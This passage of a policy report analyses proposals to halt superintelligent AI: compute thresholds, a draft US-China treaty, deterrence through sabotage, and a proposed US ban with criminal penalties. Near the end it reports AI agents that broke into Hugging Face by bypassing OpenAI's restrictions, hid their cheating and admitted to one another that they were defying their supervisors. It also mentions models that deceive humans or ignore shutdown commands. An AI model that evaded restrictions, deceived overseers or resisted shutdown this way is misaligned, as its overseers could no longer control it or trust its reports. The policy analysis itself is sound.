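| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10²³ | Difficult | Year 2 |

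At either speed, the threshold is fairly effective at its main purpose of deterring illegal training runs, because few people would wait two to five years for one to finish, especially as their chips aged.

It does much less to protect the limit on improving existing models. Sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or about ten weeks at the paper's speed. Somebody could therefore break that limit on hardware they need not declare, although the largest models might not fit in the chips' memory. The book suggested a threshold of eight chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that negotiators might need to go that low. That would double the time to about a year, or five months at the paper's speed.

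Someone could also spread training over many small sites. The draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, so ten sites of 16 chips training one model would be illegal. Together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. Each site's chips would draw only about 11 kilowatts, so satellites and electricity records would help little in finding it.

Quantities of around a thousand chips are more worrying. At the price in the paper, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken at least 100 times as many chips into China. In a year, a thousand H100s could perform about 13 times as many operations as the agreement allows for one model.

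But matching the largest current training runs, which use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, within a year would take about 8,000 chips. That is close to the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a secret project as large as today's biggest training runs, but a much lower chance of catching every breach of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. How much those smaller breaches matter depends on how fast training methods improve.

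### Limits on research

Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. Officials would divide this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

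Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that look risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Because the main chip companies employ around a million people, Scher and colleagues lean towards monitoring those companies instead of individuals.

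Some proponents of a halt also want to give AI researchers alternative work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but a government that shut down their field could presumably offer them something similar.

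### Outsiders, violators and members who leave

Members would not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Countries outside the agreement could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues also mention ending this access. The restrictions are partly meant to encourage countries to join, since members could keep buying and using chips under supervision.

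Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to name its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

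Many treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues want them in writing because they think clear consequences deter better. They cite the Stuxnet virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But a nuclear-armed country that had never signed the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. The threat is most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

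A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is hard to prevent. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options that are not in the draft, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's clusters.

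### How the halt would begin and end

MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes how governments could reach such an agreement gradually. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Later they would set up secure lines between officials, warn each other before large training runs and test verification methods together. They would agree on binding limits and bring in other countries only after taking these steps. The early steps are useful even if no halt follows, which should make them easier to support.

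The agreement has no end date, and its articles set no test for lifting the restrictions. The accompanying paper suggests possible conditions, including alignment research with a long record of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single globally monitored project to build the system. Governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment or concentrated power first. Scher and colleagues think all this could take decades.

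Formally, the Council would lift the halt by amending the agreement or raising the limits, and China and the United States would each have a veto. The vetoes would protect the halt from a government that grows impatient. But they would also let either country keep the restrictions in place after researchers had solved the problem, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed.

### Other designs

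Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. That treaty is stricter than the 2025 draft in that it forbids people to possess or use a system above the limit, as well as to train one. This would have banned models already on the market, including GPT-4. It also bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes. But it leaves most of the enforcement to an agency that members would negotiate later. Scher and colleagues supply much of what was missing, especially procedures for finding chips.

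Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* would allow far more. It caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the other two, and caps a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Today's frontier models and somewhat larger ones would remain legal. Below the caps, Aguirre relies on licences and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Both would be strictest for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He hopes this liability would persuade companies not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

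Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a model's compute total includes the compute that went into any other model whose output helped train it, so a developer could not get under the cap by distilling a declared larger system.

Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the chips themselves. A chip would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, and the governor could check the chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within a millisecond of the request, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres away. Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues, however, think a capable state could defeat the security of today's chips, and they cite an estimate of two to five years to develop something better. On-chip controls may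 therefore be good enough to police companies well before rival governments would trust them.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would require oversight of models above a compute threshold instead of a halt. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test each of these models at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work. Governments would commit to much less at the start than under a halt, and a false alarm would delay one developer instead of stopping a whole field. But the treaty depends on tests that cannot yet certify a model as safe, and on each country trusting the others' institutes. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no single official institute, and five organisations shared the role.

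| Proposal | What it forbids | Who decides | When the limits could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | The United States and China, by consensus | When both agree |
| Miotti | Training, owning or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any human-level AI | Member states, later a new agency | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
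| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP or running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | An international agency, in talks with its members | When the agency judges it safe, for example because of provable guarantees |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Continuing to develop a model that fails its audit | National AI safety institutes | When the institutes revise the threshold |

Only the two strictest would stop anyone from training a new model like those companies sell today. Aguirre's cap is meant to sit just above current practice, which makes it easier to accept, but it depends on licences and liability being enough to handle the dangers of anything below 10²⁷ FLOP.

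### Weaknesses and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and secrets might leak through inspections.

Besides the chance that a new kind of AI will need few chips, Scher and colleagues discuss how quickly a member could break out of the agreement. Because the agreement lets data centres keep operating, a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and 10²⁶ in about a month. The dispute procedure allows a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so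 that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of force to manage the risk. The agreement therefore depends far more on other states' willingness to act within days or weeks than on the wording of the limits.

Critics also object that the research limits are too broad and too vague. Scher and colleagues describe them as narrow, but a ban on designing more efficient AI chips would end much of the work of a very large industry. Officials would also have to decide which ideas "significantly increase model capabilities", often before anyone knew whether they did. In the United States, the limits might violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the state may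 restrict such knowledge when private citizens produce it.

Scher and colleagues reply that if an agreement limits only compute, better methods could still lead to superintelligence. They would begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would probably slow open research a lot, because the field depends on large teams, conferences and published results. The approach is less convincing against a secret state programme, or against a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

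Inspection raises worries about secrecy and freedom. Foreign officials would see the code and data behind every medium-sized training run, which companies and armed forces have good reason to resist. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and it lets sensitive sites, such as military data centres, rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors. This compromise is sensible, but it gives inspectors less access to the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

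The larger fear is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help governments control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse it, but argue that narrow legal powers and joint international control would reduce the danger. They also argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it distant or impossible would see only new surveillance with little benefit.

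Aguirre argues that his plan would need little surveillance. Only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and the chips would report how much computing they did without revealing the data or the models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP makes this possible because so few people can come near it. Aguirre admits that as hardware gets cheaper, the same rules would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single chips.

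## Would rival states and companies agree to stop?

A halt would need at least the United States and China to take part, and each has a reason to refuse: if it stops and the other doesn't, it may have to live with whatever the other builds. Companies deciding whether to hold back a model face much the same problem.

### When racing is the best reply

Suppose two countries each choose to stop or to race to build superintelligence. If both stop, each scores 0. If one country builds and keeps control of it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the attempt ends in disaster, both lose 100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are invented. The table shows one country's average result under two beliefs about the risk of disaster.

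| What happens | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival stops | +8.9 | −12 |
| It stops and its rival races | −10.9 | −28 |
| Both race | −1 | −20 |

For example, racing alone at a 1% risk gives 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

At a 1% risk, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, racing yields 8.9 rather than 0, and if the rival races, it yields −1 rather than −10.9. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by breaking a promise to stop, so an agreement would need penalties.

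At a 20% risk, winning is a bad outcome on average, and a country does better to stop if its rival has stopped. With these numbers, this switch happens once the risk reaches about 9%. If the rival is racing, a country still does better to race too, because the rival's project creates the danger anyway and stopping would give up the chance of winning. It is now stable for both countries to stop or for both to race, and which one happens depends largely on trust.

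The more a government fears superintelligence, the less it needs to trust its rival before agreeing to stop. If the risk of disaster is *p*, a country should stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above (1 − *p*) ÷ 10*p*. That threshold is 90% when the risk is 10%, and 40% when the risk is 20%. Inspections can provide some of the trust needed.

So persuading both governments of the danger wouldn't be enough to stop the race, but it would make an agreement much easier to keep. Persuading only one would probably achieve little, because a government that puts the risk at 1% will race regardless, and the worried government's best response is then to race too.

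The table leaves out three things that could change the answer. Countries in a close race may cut corners on safety. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than 28%, a country would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. The prize may also be smaller than people expect. If the loser could catch up within months, winning or losing would matter less, and a modest risk would be enough to make racing unattractive. Governments can also slow down a little, watch what the other side does and respond. Such repeated choices usually help cooperation, though less so if a single breakthrough could settle the contest permanently.

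### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump's public position fits the 1% column. In September 2026 he said that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). He rejected international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) also quotes him comparing people who warn that AI will "kill us all" to people who warned about global warming. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just signed a call for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but the United States and China did not sign.

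China's president, Xi Jinping, began a state visit to Washington the next day. Trump did not expect it to produce any limits on AI. He wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026).

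The countries did set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI during the visit, and they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the term in its new, broad sense. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise match closely. Both governments promise another exchange by or in November.

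Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he repeated that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

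The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result, saying that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains only Xi's general call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It omits the military understanding, the dialogue and the incident channel.

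The military understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is useful, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit how capable AI becomes, so a country could follow it and still build superintelligence.

Chinese officials speak more readily than the Trump administration about international control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said its language on existential risk was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese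 outlet.

The essay is good evidence that the party lets its theorists treat the danger as real, but much weaker evidence that China would stop. Beijing is pressing its industries to adopt AI as fast as they can, and none of these statements commits it to a limit on training. An American sceptic could add that the country that is behind would gain most from a slowdown. That is a fair reason to discount the statements, but also a reason to test them, since a government that wants to hold back the leading country may accept inspections in return.

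The United States and China each regard the other as the obstacle to cooperation on safety, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Bessent, for instance, said that American companies had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs seem likely to take up much of the agenda.

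### Companies that would stop if others did

Leaders of AI companies have sometimes said they would prefer to go more slowly if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same meeting that he too would like more time, but that rival countries were building the technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

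In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a narrower offer to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Fewer projects would then compete, but the leading one would continue, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

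Promises to stop unilaterally have been harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker policy, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. His reasoning is the same as that in the bottom half of the table, even though Anthropic says it takes the risk seriously.

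These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, because a company risks nothing by making a conditional offer when nobody expects others to meet the condition. They would be more persuasive if the companies published the terms they would accept and lobbied for a law imposing them. Such a law would not bind Chinese companies, but it could assure each American company that its American rivals would also stop, because the government can punish companies that break the rules. It could also protect them from competition law, which may forbid rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back products.

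On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman said that "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Both wanted countries to set safeguards and prevent AI's power from being concentrated in one company or country.

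Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control. None of this amounts to a pause, though a pause would need some of the same tools.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were right and promised to put AI safety at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. The companies' own government thus turned them down most clearly. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls that week for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical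 solutions.

### What earlier agreements suggest

Governments have given up dangerous technologies before, most easily when they had little use for them. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had nuclear weapons and its military saw little value in germs that might spread unpredictably. Gas is not very effective against soldiers with masks and protective suits, which helps explain why 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer were easier to give up because manufacturers could sell substitutes.

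AI falls far short of this condition. Companies already earn large revenues from it, and both governments expect it to bring military and economic power. Narrower AI could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, such as new medicines, but not the advantage over a rival.

Nuclear weapons are therefore a closer comparison, but a discouraging one for a complete halt. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first, objected to giving up its veto over punishments, and tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement would face a similar dispute over which step comes first, since the leading country would want proof that the controls work before giving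 up its lead.

The nuclear powers had more success in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit their spread, as did American protection for allies and the difficulty of making highly enriched uranium and plutonium. But the treaty left the five nuclear powers it recognised with their arsenals. Similarly, the United States and China might find it easier to keep superintelligence from everyone else than to give it up themselves. That would leave fewer competitors, but the two countries would still be racing to build it.

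Washington and Moscow did later limit their own forces. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their sites. But each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to protect itself, so neither could have gained much by cheating. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and the last treaty capping the two countries' long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

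Agreements also need some way to catch cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did much better. In 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had started rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. AI is somewhere between these cases. Large data centres are easy to see, but a new training method doesn't release a chemical that scientists can measure.

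Chip production is unusually concentrated, so at least for now, members of an AI agreement could put heavy pressure on countries that refused to join. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them in ozone-damaging chemicals. It also paid poorer countries to switch to alternatives, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it.

The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and an agreement to stop superintelligent AI may be timing. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. There have been warnings about AI, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but none as clear as the ozone hole. If the argument for stopping is right, governments can't safely wait for a warning that clear.

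The successful treaties also survived violations that would be intolerable with superintelligence. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and later killed more people with chemical weapons. The treaty continued, and most countries still have no such weapons. A superintelligence treaty that worked equally well might fail completely, because a single violation could be enough to create a superintelligence.

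### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some people think fear could stop states from building superintelligence even if a treaty cannot. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the system or lost control of it, so rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes the situation the major powers face.

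Under MAIM, a rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then recruit insiders to interfere with training, or use cyberattacks to damage the chips or the power supply. If those failed, it could threaten to bomb the data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also allows force, but under MAIM a state would act on its own judgement, without a treaty. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is seeking dominance.

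If sabotage were certain to work, a country racing alone could no longer expect the 8.9 in the table, and it would have much less reason to start. A losing country's threat of sabotage is also fairly credible, because with no hope of winning it expects −10.9 even at a 1% risk of disaster. If a strike would either end the race or start a war as bad as the disaster, the losing country would do better to strike as long as the chance of war was below about 11%, or 28% if it put the risk from superintelligence at 20%.

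Those same figures show why critics consider MAIM unstable, since it could make an attack on a nuclear power look reasonable. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes, or it may lose the ability to strike at all. That gives every state a reason to attack early, and the leader a reason to hide its project, move it underground or finish it quickly.

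States would also struggle to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a state could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clear red lines, and that states would have to draw them well before the final danger. A company that automates its own research may give outsiders few signs that it has crossed one.

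Defenders can reply that nuclear deterrence also involved vague threats and several near-disasters, and that states may sabotage each other's projects whether or not anybody recommends it. This is probably true, and it makes the proposals for openness and warning worthwhile in any case. But it doesn't show that the threats would work for long. A project could use stolen plans, spare chips and copied weights to restart after an attack, so each act of sabotage may delay it by only months.

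A later variant replaces the bombs with shared control of compute. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest mutual off-switches for chip clusters. A government could then stop a forbidden project within minutes without killing anyone, which makes the threat more believable and a war less likely.

But each country would have to give its main rival power over hospitals, banks and other services that run on the same chips. The switches would attract hackers, and in a crisis each side might be tempted to use its switch first. They would also require the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary, because both countries would have to install them and prove that they had no other chips. Otherwise, a government with a large enough hidden cluster could switch off its rival's chips and carry on alone.

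## What would a national ban or pause do?

Even without a treaty, a government can restrict developers on its own territory. The most far-reaching attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September.

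The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes that the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It is still useful to study because people could go to prison under it, which makes its wording matter far more than an open letter's.

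Sanders and Casar base much of their case on the companies' own promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. The sponsors complain that neither company has taken meaningful action to keep its promise. Several AI company employees have endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking personally, said he thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

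### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that either outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors have already narrowed the first part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Under the text of 23 September, a system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks to be covered, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). AGI, which only equals humans, would have been illegal under the summary but might stay legal under the later wording until it surpassed them.

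Another part of the bill would probably affect developers much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving "uplift", or practical help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

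One trait is enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even for internal use. Without the ban on internal use, a company could keep its best system private and use it to build the next one. The ban on possession might also apply to a university that had downloaded a powerful open model.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

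After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, advised by a board of independent experts. Requiring a plan in advance makes sense because a finished model is hard to contain, but officials would have to judge the plan before anyone knew what the system could do.

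Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a largely new regulator, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If an AI department took as long to issue its rules, the pause would last about two and a half years.

Smaller training runs would continue in the meantime, unless the resulting systems showed a forbidden trait. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in about 2.1 years a run just under 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, this would take one year. The pause could lose much of its effect before the department was ready to replace it.

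The exit condition also gives the president a lot of power. A president who disliked the pause could hire quickly and issue weak rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave jobs empty, since few agencies are ever fully staffed. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in either case, but the same department would enforce it. A supporter of the bill might prefer an end date that only Congress could change, or a list of tests that the rules must include.

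### Penalties, destruction and diplomacy

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Most American companies are chartered by a state such as Delaware, so a federal charter would at least give the federal government a charter it could revoke itself.

Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. A prosecutor might argue that anyone who starts a large training run, with its unpredictable results, knowingly risks creating a forbidden trait. The threat of prison could deter many runs that would have turned out to be legal. Supporters may welcome that effect, but developers would resent it.

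The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Both jobs are difficult, because further training can often restore an ability that developers have trained a model to suppress, and destroying the original leaves any copies intact. If a system really could overpower humanity, officials might not be able to destroy it. The department's power would be most useful against a model that met the first definition but was still under control.

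Finally, the bill would require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence, using export controls and help from allies. The courts leave treaty negotiations to the president, so Congress could do little to make a reluctant president negotiate. The American pause would begin whether or not other countries joined.

### Would today's models already be illegal?

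OpenAI's Astra is a good test case. The table applies the main clauses to a frontier model of that kind.

| Clause | Would a late-2026 frontier model meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (3 September summary) | Probably | Which humans |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (23 September text) | Yes against typical adults on written work, doubtful against specialists | Which humans, and how officials count domains |
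| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not | Forecasts, since nobody can safely test it |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | Whether automating part of the work is enough |
| Gets round restrictions to hack computers | Yes | Little |
| Deceives humans | Yes | Whether deception needs intent |
| Modifies its own functions | Unclear | Whether changing its tools and instructions counts |
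| Helps design weapons of mass destruction | Unclear | How much help, and to whom |
| Training used at least 10²⁵ operations | Yes | The developer's records |

The comparison with humans is the most problematic part of the main definition. In a hypothetical test of 20 domains, a model might beat the typical adult in 15, the typical professional in 9 and the best expert in 4. It would be illegal by the first standard and legal by the other two. Officials could also change the result by splitting mathematics into five domains or adding skills such as comforting a child, because "most" has no fixed meaning until someone lists the domains.

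Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets the second definition, and the same is true of the one in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The September summary had given overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as an example of disempowerment. Undermining a government takes much less than taking over the world, and a large propaganda campaign might qualify.

The precursor traits are easier to observe, and current models already show some of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to do so. According to Axios, they also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI would probably struggle to argue that those models lacked the hacking trait.

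The evidence on AI research is closer to the threshold, and people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has sped it up "greatly". Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the earlier pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be below 1.5, because AI accounts for more than half of the increase. On this simple reading, AI made progress at least a third faster and at most twice as fast.

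Reason says the argument hardly matters, because the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without a qualifying adverb. The sponsors' press release claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the leading companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the precursor ban doesn't cover every frontier model. If all of them were permanently banned, the bill would have little reason to pause them temporarily or to offer charters to the companies that build them. The department could hardly supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from a system if possessing it were a crime. Courts usually avoid readings that make parts of a law pointless, so a judge might limit the ban to systems much closer to superintelligence. The phrase "could lead to" would support this narrower reading.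 A poker program, for example, deceives humans when it bluffs, but nobody expects it to become superintelligent.

Still, few executives would risk 20 years in prison by relying on that argument. Under the current wording, American companies would most likely stop frontier work immediately and withdraw some existing products until a court or the department told them what was legal. Casar is excited about medical breakthroughs and has said that the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors may not intend so broad an effect.

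Congress could narrow the definition. An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley's S. 2938, adds the ability to operate autonomously for long periods as a criterion, according to a summary on the legislative site Congress Docket. The bill also sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Congress could also have the department publish a list of tests and human comparison groups, and protect developers from prosecution if their models pass the tests. That would give developers fair warning, but they could train their models to pass.

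### Freezing data centres instead

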